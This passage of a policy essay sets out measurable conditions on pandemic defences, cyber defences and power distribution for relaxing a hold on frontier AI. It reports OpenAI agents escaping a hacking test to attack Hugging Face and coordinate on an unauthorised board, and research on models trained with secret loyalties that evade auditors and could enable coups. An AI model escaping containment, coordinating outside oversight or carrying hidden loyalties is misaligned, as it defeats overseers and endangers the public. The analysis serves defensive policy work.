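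The usual protections are to separate the people who test from the people who decide, publish the standard, give the agency's head a fixed term and let companies appeal to a court. A statute would help with most of these, and would make the agency harder to reorganise by informal order. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding.

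These powers should be limited because they could be abused, but that danger is a weak reason to do without them. A government frightened by a new model will use whatever power is available if it has no proper procedure, as the US government did in June. A law with a published standard and a right of appeal would probably protect a company better than such an improvised order.

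## How good would defences against engineered pandemics have to be?

A government that can stop the next dangerous model still has to deal with what people can do with the models they already have. Engineered pandemics are the usual example. A virus that passes from person to person can spread worldwide from a single release. Defences against a virus also take longer to build than defences in computing. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, but a vaccine needs trials and factories, and cleaner air needs equipment in millions of rooms.

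### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Free software for this exists, but many companies do not screen well. Researchers at MIT sent 38 suppliers an order that screening should have stopped, and 36 filled it, as Miller reports in *AI Bioweapons* (2026).

American screening policy has stalled. The *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screen orders, according to ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. Legis1 (2026) reported that more than a year later, the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether they had done so.

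The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan bill, went to committee in January. AEI, a Washington think tank, says it would make nucleic acid synthesis screening mandatory for every supplier with American customers and would check compliance with audits and test orders. Mandatory screening has unusually wide support. HEAL Security's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June open letter whose cause is supported by both the heads of the major AI companies and AI sceptics.

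Screening works best against individuals and small groups. A policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) concludes that governments mostly cannot block a state weapons programme and have to deter it instead. The other defences matter whoever the attacker is, and most also work against natural outbreaks.

### Noticing an outbreak early

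Most disease monitoring looks for known diseases. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can find a virus that nobody was looking for. One wastewater sample covers thousands of people, but very little of the material in it comes from human viruses. Nasal swabs give a clearer signal but cover far fewer people. Wastewater from aircraft could also help, because long-distance travellers can spread a new virus quickly. But McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, cautions that success can depend more on how much other microbes obscure the signal than on whom you sample.

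While an outbreak is growing steadily, the benefit of early warning is easy to calculate. If infections double every d days, responding t days earlier means starting with

2^(−t/d)

times as many cases. With a doubling time of five days, ten days' earlier detection means a quarter as many cases. With a doubling time of three days, it means a tenth. The benefit disappears if officials spend those ten days deciding whether to believe the alarm.

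Today's systems are pilots. In November 2025 the Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025), a project of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, was sampling wastewater at 31 sites in 19 cities and collecting 400 to 800 swabs a week. Suppose that one person in 1,000 in a city is infected. The chance that n random swabs include at least one infected person is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

For 600 swabs, this is about 45 percent, even if all of them come from that one city. Reaching 95 percent would take about 3,000 swabs a week. If the laboratory needs a week to produce a result, infections will have grown 2.6-fold in that time. To raise the alarm at one in 1,000, the programme would have to detect the virus at about one in 2,600, which takes nearly 8,000 swabs a week.

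Wastewater sequencing should reduce that number. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* describes a statistical method for estimating how sensitive the sequencing is, which planners could use to decide how much to buy. They would also need to decide who acts on an alarm about an unknown virus before anyone is known to be ill.

### Respirators for the people who keep things running

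A respirator is a tight-fitting mask that filters the air its wearer breathes. Unlike a vaccine, it works against an unfamiliar airborne virus from the first day of an outbreak. If respirators let power-station operators, nurses and lorry drivers work safely, other people can stay at home without losing electricity, care or food.

The United States has about 85 million essential workers outside health care. If each of them used five disposable respirators a week for six months, they would need 11 billion. In January 2022 the national stockpile held roughly 750 million, and the government then offered 400 million to the public. That would have left about four for each of those workers. The stockpile still consists mostly of foreign-made disposables, and increasing the supply in an emergency can take months, according to the Center for Health Security's *Reusable respirators are needed in the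 Strategic National Stockpile* (2025).

Reusable respirators are a much better choice for a long emergency. The Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) recommends a first purchase of 200,000 for about $10 million, or $50 each. That is enough for one in 425 of the 85 million. Buying one for each of them at the same price would cost about $4.3 billion, plus spare filters. Reusables are also cheaper to stockpile. For a population of one million, the National Academies' *Reusable Elastomeric Respirators in Health Care* (2019) puts the yearly cost at $74,000 to $127,000, compared with $512,000 to $1,001,000 for disposables.

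The respirators also have to be close to the people who need them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* proposes keeping at least one at the workplace for each critical worker. For countries that don't have enough when a pandemic starts, *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) suggests stopgaps such as using unused private-sector equipment and housing vital workers safely on site.

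### Cleaner indoor air

People who share a room can infect each other without ever getting close, because small particles stay in the air. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of infectious particles settles at

C = E / (λV)

where E is the number that people breathe out per hour, V is the room's volume, and λ is the number of equivalent air changes per hour. Opening a window raises λ by replacing the air. A filter or an ultraviolet lamp raises it by removing or disabling what is in the air. Going from two air changes to ten cuts the concentration by 80 percent, though this does much less for two people talking face to face.

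Air filters are proven and available now, but they can be noisy and need maintenance. Far-ultraviolet light (far-UVC), with wavelengths of 200 to 235 nanometres, can treat the whole of an occupied room, whereas older germicidal lamps shine only near the ceiling. In one test it was as effective as 184 air changes an hour, according to Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*. American health officials recommend at least five for workplaces, and operating rooms require 20.

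Someone at a nonprofit that promotes far-UVC wrote that article, and the test used bacteria, although airborne coronaviruses are more susceptible to far-UVC. A strong result in a test room also does not show how many infections the lamps would prevent in a school. *Assessing the safety of new germicidal far-UVC technologies* finds that current evidence supports using the lamps within existing exposure guidelines. But Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025) notes that manufacturers and building owners have no standard rules for safety and performance. So governments could require filters in hospitals today, but would need standards and field trials before requiring far-UVC.

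### Vaccines and treatments within 100 days

The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 took up in 2021, is the clearest existing target for medical defences. Within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat, the world should have accurate rapid tests, a first treatment with emergency authorisation, and an authorised vaccine that manufacturers are ready to produce at scale. In 2020, the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine got emergency authorisation 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome.

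The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) describes the target as "not yet achievable in many areas". Only three vaccine candidates for its priority diseases moved to a later stage of trials in the latest year it covers. Research funding fell by 18 percent for COVID-19 in 2024 and by 29 percent for the other priority diseases. H5N1 bird flu, which has infected poultry, cattle and some people in the United States, received only $50 million, which the secretariat compares with spending before 2020 on coronaviruses related to the one that causes COVID-19.

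Funding for technologies that manufacturers can adapt to many diseases did rise by 21 percent. But the US government is also the largest funder of these technologies, and in August 2025 it cancelled 22 projects on mRNA, the technology behind the fastest COVID-19 vaccines. It valued the cuts at $500 million. The secretariat is due to close in March 2027, so someone else will have to track progress.

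AI is already helping with vaccine design. A coronavirus vaccine that Cambridge researchers designed with AI appeared safe in its first human trial and produced an immune response to several coronaviruses, as Cara reports in *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines—and It's Working* (2026). Better design shortens only part of the process, because people still have to recruit volunteers, wait for immune responses and fill vials.

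Even 100 days is a long time to wait for a vaccine. If 1,000 people have the virus at the start and infections double every five days, they will double 20 times in 100 days and pass a billion. If other defences stretch the doubling time to 25 days, infections will double only four times and reach 16,000. A country that relied on vaccines alone would therefore need them much faster than anyone is promising.

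### A condition with numbers in it

The overall standard follows from how outbreaks grow. Let R be the average number of people whom each infected person infects without any defences. An outbreak shrinks if

R · (1 − a) · (1 − b) < 1

where a and b are the shares of transmission that two independent defences prevent. If R is 2.5 and cleaner air and respirators each prevent 40 percent, R falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks. If R is 6, the same defences leave it at 2.2, and people would also have to stay at home until a vaccine arrived. A readiness condition should therefore state which outbreak it is for. An R of 2.5 would be a reasonable minimum, with a harder case as a stress test.

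To meet the standard in the table, defences would have to slow an outbreak and keep essential services running until vaccines or treatments are available. This is easier than preventing every infection, and Scher and colleagues' doubts about biological defence may be justified if that is the goal. The standard is based on performance because countries' scores on preparedness indices were a poor guide to how they coped with COVID-19. The thresholds and building times are rough, because no official body has set them for this purpose.

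| Defence | Candidate test | Time to build | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Every supplier screens; auditors place 59 test orders in a row that suppliers stop | 1–2 years after a law passes | Suppliers and their customers |
| Early detection | Alarm before one person in 1,000 in any large city is infected, with results within a week | 2–4 years | Governments |
| Respirators | One reusable respirator for every essential worker, at or near the workplace, with filters for six months | 2–4 years | Governments and large employers |
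| Cleaner air | Ten equivalent air changes an hour in hospitals, care homes and essential workplaces | 3–5 years with filters; longer for far-UVC | Building owners, with subsidies |
| Vaccines and treatments | A full rehearsal with an unfamiliar virus, showing that all three products could be ready in 100 days | 5 years or more | Mainly governments, with industry and foundations |

If suppliers stopped all 59 test orders, that would show with 95 percent confidence that they stop at least 95 percent of orders like them. Organisers could test early detection by adding harmless genetic markers to samples without telling the laboratory which ones. The vaccine test is the hardest to run realistically, because a rehearsal cannot include a large trial of a vaccine against a disease nobody has.

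Screening and respirators look cheap for what they offer, but the full set of defences is expensive. In 2021 the White House estimated that transforming America's pandemic defences would cost about $65 billion over seven to ten years. Political commitment takes time as well. BlueDot's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* allows two to three years of campaigning to get one government to commit to a proper stockpile. Governments that wanted the money sooner could charge AI companies a levy, since those companies would gain most from meeting the condition.

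### How much AI helps a beginner

The case for tying pandemic defences to AI depends on whether stronger models make an attack more likely. AI already helps a lot with written and computer-based tasks. OpenAI's o3, released in early 2025, beat 94 percent of virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. In tests for the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, beginners with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan, compared with beginners who had only the internet.

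In a real laboratory, the effect almost disappeared. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model work with viruses. Half had the internet, and the other half also had the best models of mid-2025 without their safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Many experts had expected a larger effect, as the organisers say in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

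Nine successes are too few to settle much. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have reduced a beginner's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

Some people take the result as evidence that tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only with practice, protects the public. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), of SecureBio, call inexperience a weak security strategy in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, a policy institute, re-examined the trial's records. It found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. If bad advice was the obstacle, the reassuring result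 is already out of date. But lack of skill may have been part of the obstacle, and only another laboratory trial with current models could show how large a part.

Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Kaelber's *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) reports that the company described five cases in which users hid their countries while asking for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases don't show what the users could have built, but a trained scientist needs much less help than the trial's participants did.

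SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found OpenAI's newest flagship highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models. These results do not suggest a sudden jump, which weakens the case for stopping at exactly this point. But the lack of a jump does not make the existing capability safe, particularly once open-weight models match it.

### Worth doing anyway

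Respirators, clean air and fast vaccines would save lives in a natural pandemic, and cleaner air might also reduce seasonal flu. Governments should therefore build these defences whatever happens with AI. Critics can then argue that making them a condition for ending a hold adds only delay.

This objection's weak point is that governments have known all this since 2020 and have cut the funding anyway. Making these defences a condition for resuming AI scaling would set a deadline and lead AI companies to lobby for respirators. But a government that wanted the hold to continue could leave the stockpile unfunded. Letting companies pay for the missing equipment would reduce that risk.

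The cost of waiting still has to be worth paying. Suppose that, until the defences are ready, a stronger model would raise the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic by Δp, that such a pandemic would kill D people, and that a year of stronger AI would save B lives. Counting only those lives, waiting is worthwhile if

Δp · D > B

If Δp is one in 1,000 and D is 20 million, waiting a year prevents 20,000 expected deaths. About 60 million people die every year, so stronger AI would do more good than waiting if it prevented even one in 1,000 of those deaths. If D is a billion, waiting a year prevents a million expected deaths, and stronger AI would have to prevent more than one death in 60 to do more good. Much of the dispute is therefore about how likely the very worst pandemics are, and nobody has good data on that.

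Δp also measures only the danger that the next model adds, not the danger from existing models, which keep spreading during a hold. The defences are therefore urgent with or without a hold, and a long hold cannot replace them.

The best version of the condition would at first cover only screening, early detection and respirators, which could plausibly be ready within about four years. Governments could require these before the first relaxation of a hold if tests showed that the next models would add substantially to the danger. Cleaner air could follow in stages, starting with hospitals. The 100-day vaccine target should stay a goal with its own funding, because the world has been working towards it since 2021 and a hold that depended on it might never end.

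## How good would cyber defences have to be?

Cyber readiness should be easier to judge than pandemic readiness, because criminals attack computers every day and professional testers can imitate them fairly safely, while nobody can release a real virus to test a country's defences. AI helps attackers as well as defenders find software flaws, so security depends heavily on whether defenders fix a flaw before attackers use it.

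### Fixing a flaw before someone uses it

Suppose a clock starts when anyone, on either side, first finds a flaw. The time to fix runs until a particular system has the repair installed. The time to attack runs until somebody can use the flaw against that system. If the fix takes longer, the system is exposed for

window = time to fix − time to attack

If defenders fix a flaw before attackers can exploit it, there is no window for attack. AI can shorten the time that each side needs, but not equally. To fix a flaw, someone has to confirm it, write a repair that breaks nothing else, and get every owner to install it. AI helps most with the first two steps. Installation depends on owners who may be busy or have forgotten that they own the machine.

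Releasing a fix also helps attackers, because they can compare the new version with the old one and work out what was wrong. After that, every day of delay in installing the fix matters. If half of the remaining systems get it every h days, the share still exposed after t days is

2^(−t/h)

If h is seven days, an attack on day 14 still reaches a quarter of the systems. Out of 1,000 hospitals, that is 250. Getting that number down to 50 takes about 30 days. Many of the last 250 will probably be the hospitals with the fewest technical staff, which would also cope worst with an attack.

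### Mythos and early access for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public, because the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

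Anthropic gave defenders access first. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and several other large companies joined at launch, along with more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. By 2 June, the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare.

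Early access worked for finding flaws, but repairing them was slower. Anthropic called verifying, disclosing and patching the new bottleneck. One example is PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026), a member of that team, counts 15 flaws published in the 15 weeks from 1 July. The team also closed 106 reports that were mistaken, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. It uses AI to sort and check reports, but a person decides every case, and ruling out a false report can take as long as confirming a real one.

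The Glasswing partners found an average of about 200 serious flaws each in eight weeks. A team that handled one a week would need nearly four years to get through 200. Apple and Microsoft have far more staff than PHP, but a lot of essential software depends on small teams like PHP's.

The head start was also short. By early May, four weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. A rival company having the capability is much less dangerous than criminals having it. But in June Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as strong as Mythos within six to 12 months, so as early as December 2026, and warned that those developers might release them without safeguards. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the best defensive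 tools, but its programme had only about 200 members in June. Anthropic has since opened three levels of access to security professionals who qualify.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from METR and the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Cotra said the agents kept coordinating even after they had found the answers to the test, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

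OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to an internal prototype that the company never meant to release. Restricting its release would have made no difference, and outside defenders could not use it to test their own systems first. A condition on cyber defences that applied only when a company released a model would not cover this kind of attack. The condition has to apply before the company trains the model, or at least before the company lets it act on a computer with any route to the internet.

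The incident is weaker evidence about how well society would cope. Amodei points out that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but the agents were looking for test answers rather than trying to shut anything down, and their main target was a technology company. A hospital might have done much worse against the same agents, or they might never have attacked one.

### The PHP flaws of October

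October's emergency came from two flaws in PHP, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take over a web server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the first signs of one of them to 2024. PHP's developers then knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw and could not agree on a fix. Some fixes would have broken existing websites, and others would have required changes from many outside programmers. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure".

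The foundation had PHP scanned with Mythos earlier in 2026, but the repair became its top priority only on 11 August, when a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP with AI, reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day, which suggests that attackers with similar tools could have found it too.

PHP's developers released the fix on 21 October, 71 days later. They released it one day ahead of schedule because word had leaked. Calif had published a video of its attack by mistake. The foundation says that Chainguard, a software distributor, also released the repaired code early (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). The first attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). If those attempts had worked, even the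 website owners who installed the fix fastest would have been exposed for four days.

The attempts to exploit PHP2Shell do not seem to have worked. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that by 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful one. As of 26 October there were still no reports of mass exploitation. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes 35 successful attacks, all on decoy servers that a researcher had set up in a way that favoured the attacker. On 30 October, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that website owners had largely escaped a wave of mass hacks.

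Defenders deserve some of the credit. Companies and governments rushed to install the fix and took hundreds of websites offline, and Japanese banks disconnected too. Luck also helped, because the flaws were harder to exploit than Germany's cyber agency had expected. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria noted in late October that none of the public attack code seemed to work, while the firms with working versions had kept them private. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been an emergency or an overreaction.

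A government therefore should not count a quiet October as proof that it is ready, because the next flaw may be easy to exploit. The speed of patching is better evidence, and it was not encouraging. Nearly 30 million servers still lacked the fix two weeks after its release, according to Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Disconnecting systems to protect them from hackers also does harm, because a bank that is offline can do little for its customers.

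### Equipment that nobody can update

PHP's developers patched only version 8.2 and later. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them with versions too old to receive updates. The security company Cisco Talos estimates that about half of the vulnerable systems may never get a patch. Among them, Sanabria mentions 12-year-old home routers and the control pages of office equipment, which he considers low risk as long as untrusted networks cannot reach them.

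Hospitals and water utilities have a harder version of this problem. A medical scanner or a pump controller can stay in service for 20 years, long after its manufacturer has stopped writing updates or gone out of business. Even where an update exists, staff may have to stop the equipment to install it and then check that it still works safely. If a share u of systems can never take the fix, the share exposed after t days becomes

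u + (1 − u) · 2^(−t/h)

If u is 15 percent, roughly the proportion of outdated versions in the PHP analysis, and h is seven days, an attack on day 14 reaches 36 percent of systems rather than 25 percent. If u is 50 percent, it reaches more than 60 percent. The exposed share never falls below u, however long the owners wait.

Owners can reduce u by replacing old equipment or isolating it. A hospital could take an old scanner off the internet and let it exchange data only with one well-protected computer. This is often much cheaper than buying a new scanner, but the hospital would need to check the setup regularly, because someone is likely to eventually reconnect the scanner for convenience.

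### What a cyber condition could measure

A workable condition would test how quickly people fix critical systems, how well those systems withstand a realistic attack, and how soon services recover if the defences fail. The thresholds below are rough suggestions for discussion.

| Ability | Candidate threshold | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing fixes | Developers of widely used software release a fix within 30 days of confirming a critical flaw | Dated records of reports and releases |
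| Installing fixes | In each critical sector, owners fix or isolate 95 percent of affected systems within 14 days of a fix, and 99 percent within 30 | Internet scans, operators' reports and surprise inspections |
| Withstanding attack | Testers using the strongest available AI fail to interrupt essential services at any of 29 operators chosen at random | Two-week exercises, on copies of any system where a mistake could injure someone |
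| Recovering | Emergency care, water and power continue by hand, and core computer systems return within 24 hours | Surprise drills that begin with the main network and its online backups out of action |

PHP's fix took 71 days, far too long to have passed the first test. The second test requires owners to halve the number of exposed systems about every 3.2 days, more than twice as fast as in the seven-day example. Each sector has to pass separately, so that well-staffed banks can't make up for neglected waterworks in the average.

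The attack exercise measures interruptions rather than break-ins, because good testers can usually get in somewhere. As with the planted faults, if 29 operators in a row avoid an interruption, that is enough to show that at least nine in ten operators could probably hold out against attackers as strong as the testers. The testers could come from the same public agencies that evaluate frontier models.

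Installation is the easiest of the four to track. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* already follows the spread of the PHP fixes by country and version, updated hourly. But different companies get very different totals. The analysis Greig cites found 5.1 million addresses running PHP, while Kaspersky counted nearly 30 million servers that still needed the fix. *Censys takes census of the Internet like no one else* (Lake, 2026) explains why the totals differ. A government would have to settle on one method and one list of critical systems in advance. Outside scans also miss most of the systems inside a hospital, so inspectors would need to check those in person.

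A list of critical systems will leave out many ordinary ones, such as home routers and small shops' websites. Attackers can hijack these in large numbers and use them to attack the critical ones. Securing them all is unrealistic, but the exercises should include an attack from thousands of hijacked systems at once.

### Working through the backlog

A hold would help because a model at a fixed level can find only so many flaws with a given amount of effort. Suppose it can find N flaws in a country's critical software. If developers fix f of them a week and accidentally add g new ones, they clear the backlog in

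N / (f − g)

weeks. With 400 flaws, ten fixes a week and two new flaws a week, that takes 50 weeks. Now suppose that a stronger model arrives halfway through and finds another 400. The backlog jumps from 200 to 600, and at the end of the year developers have 400 left, as many as they started with. They have worked just as hard, but they are no closer to finishing.

Without a hold, defenders seem unlikely to have enough time to patch. If a flaw took as long to repair as PHP's did, and installing the fix on 95 percent of systems took another 30 days, the whole process would take about 100 days. That is more than three times as long as Mythos's lead over GPT-5.5.

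N may be larger than expected, however. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws on 19 November, including one they had only partly repaired in October. Examining software closely tends to reveal more flaws, and rushed fixes can leave some behind. Attackers can also get more out of an existing model by running it for longer or giving it better tools. Defenders still need to finish before the adaptation buffer runs out.

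Companies can at least introduce fewer new flaws. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos to check new code before they release it, which lowers g. Such checks may matter more as AI writes more of the world's software.

### Passing today's test and facing tomorrow's attacker

A country could meet all four thresholds one year and be defenceless against the next generation of models a year later. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months of his September essay, agents as misaligned as those in the OpenAI incident could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to Axios, researchers say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

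The objection is strongest against the attack exercise, whose result depends directly on how good the attacker is, and weaker against the other measures. A utility that can install a fix in two days can do so no matter who found the flaw. A hospital that can run on paper and restore its records within a day is better off against any attacker, although a stronger one might also find and destroy its backups. Some repairs also last. Both of October's PHP flaws involved errors in handling memory, and programmers can rule out most such errors by using memory-safe languages. Anthropic lists rewriting old software in these languages among the defensive jobs Mythos can do.

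Organisers can also make the exercise harder without building a stronger model, by giving the testers the software's source code, a working staff password, or control of one computer inside the hospital. An operator that keeps its services running even then does not depend on keeping attackers out, which is the part of defence that better models are most likely to defeat. But these head starts imitate only some of what a stronger attacker could do, because it might also use methods that no one has thought of yet.

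So a pass would justify relaxing a hold by one step, but not ending it. After that, defenders should get the new model first, and testers should repeat the exercises with it before the company releases it more widely or trains a stronger one. Those exercises would need far better containment than OpenAI had in July.

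## What would show that power and income are shared widely enough?

Nobody can test a country's distribution of power the way testers can attack a hospital's computers to check their defences. There are also three separate risks to consider. A few people might use obedient AI to seize power. Everyone else might slowly lose influence as AI takes over the work that made them necessary. Or wages might collapse while the income from AI goes to its owners. A country could be well protected against one of these risks and still be exposed to the other two.

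### A coup with very few people

Seizing a country has always taken the cooperation of many people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could replace them. A president or chief executive could build an AI workforce that answers to them personally. Someone could plant a hidden loyalty in a model, which might pass it on to the models it helps to build, until models with that loyalty were running inside the army. Or a small group could have sole access to the best systems for hacking, weapons design and planning. According to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, even if companies align their AIs, a tiny group or a single person would effectively control the world's only superintelligences for some months.

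Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that anyone could seize power with today's models: a chief executive has no army, employees leak, and rivals are only a few months behind. These reasons get weaker as governments hand administration, policing and weapons to AI, because whoever controls the model then controls those too. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world but describes its scope as highly uncertain.

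The matching condition is that no individual, however senior, can secretly instruct or alter a frontier model. This is hard to certify because, as Kwon and colleagues show in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already train open-weight models to have secret loyalties that auditors miss when they can only send the model questions. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that a loyalty may depend on one narrow trigger, or the model may constantly judge when to act on it. For example, a model that overlooked evidence against one general would behave normally in almost every test.

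Auditors would therefore need the weights and training data, as they did in Anthropic's exercise in finding a hidden objective. A company could also require people from two separate organisations to approve every change to a model's weights, training data or standing instructions, and keep a log that nobody can edit. To test these safeguards, organisers could have a senior insider try to secretly build a loyalty into one of several models and see whether the auditors find it. A single missed loyalty might be enough for a coup, and even 29 successes in a row would show only that the auditors probably catch at least nine in ten.

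The choice of auditor matters as much as the method. FAI's *Conflict of Interest* points out that every institution now able to evaluate American frontier models belongs to the executive branch. Officials there have good reason to check models for loyalty to a company or to China, but none to check for loyalty to the president. At least one audit team should therefore answer to Congress or the courts.

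### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without anyone plotting to take it. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need them. A government funded by taxes on workers has to keep them educated and reasonably content. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less.

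If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, elections could continue but matter less and less. Competition would speed this up, since firms that insisted on slow human supervision would lose business to firms that didn't, and states would face similar pressure from their rivals. People might get richer but have less say in decisions or, worse, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy until they struggled to afford necessities.

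The process might not stay gradual. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises several such accounts for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. This is questionable, because a society in serious turmoil might stop building data centres. Voters might also notice that they are losing power and pass laws to protect themselves, since their right to vote does not depend on having a job. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence those laws. They add that some remedies just move the problem, since people who lose their jobs and live on state support would depend on a state that no longer needs them.

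"Gradual Disempowerment" suggests tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and how complicated legislation has become. But it lists the tipping points as an open research question, so for now a government could treat these measures as a warning but couldn't use them to decide when to stop.

One condition officials could check today is that several independent developers and states have comparable systems. People could then switch suppliers if one tried to dictate terms, and a coup would be harder. Anthropic (2026) tested misbehaving agents this summer using frontier models from six developers: itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. That is a fair rough count of developers, but they come from only two countries. The Chinese developers have also trailed by an average of seven months, so a rule that counted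 only systems within six months of the leader might leave the United States as the only qualifying country.

A simple count also hides differences in size. Economists often use an effective number instead,

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

where each s is one party's share. Six developers of equal size give N = 6, but if one has 75 percent of the computing power and the others 5 percent each, N is only about 1.7. By country, with 72 percent of AI compute in the United States and 10 percent in China, N is at most 1.9, however thinly the rest is spread. A condition could require N to be at least three.

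Having many AI developers would do little about the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a hundred competing developers might push people out of decisions faster than one would. A second test could help by requiring a ministry, a court and a large bank each to switch AI suppliers within a month, and to make their most important decisions without AI for a week. An institution that failed would have lost much of its ability to refuse what its AI recommended.

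### When companies and states no longer need workers

In some oil-rich countries, rulers neglect schools and roads because their money comes from oil. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect on the incentives of companies and governments everywhere. Once machines can do the work, investing in people will no longer pay, and people who cannot earn will have little to bargain with.

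The economist Restrepo, who also advises Anthropic, models the extreme case. Once AI can do all the work that growth depends on, output rises in proportion to compute and labour added together. Suppose it would take H units of compute to do everything that people do, and that Q units are available. Labour's share of income is then roughly

H / (H + Q)

A worker's wage settles at the value of the compute that could do the same job. If there is nine times as much compute as it would take to do all the work people do, workers get 10 percent of income, and if there is 99 times as much, they get 1 percent. Wages could therefore hold steady while almost all the growth went to the owners of computers.

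Many economists doubt this will happen. The policy group ARI (2025) reports that they often point to centuries of technology that created more jobs than it destroyed. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, expects the same of AI, according to Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, think developers could build AI that makes human expertise more valuable, which would make the outcome partly a matter of choice. Norway found oil and still looks after its citizens, probably because it was already a solid democracy.

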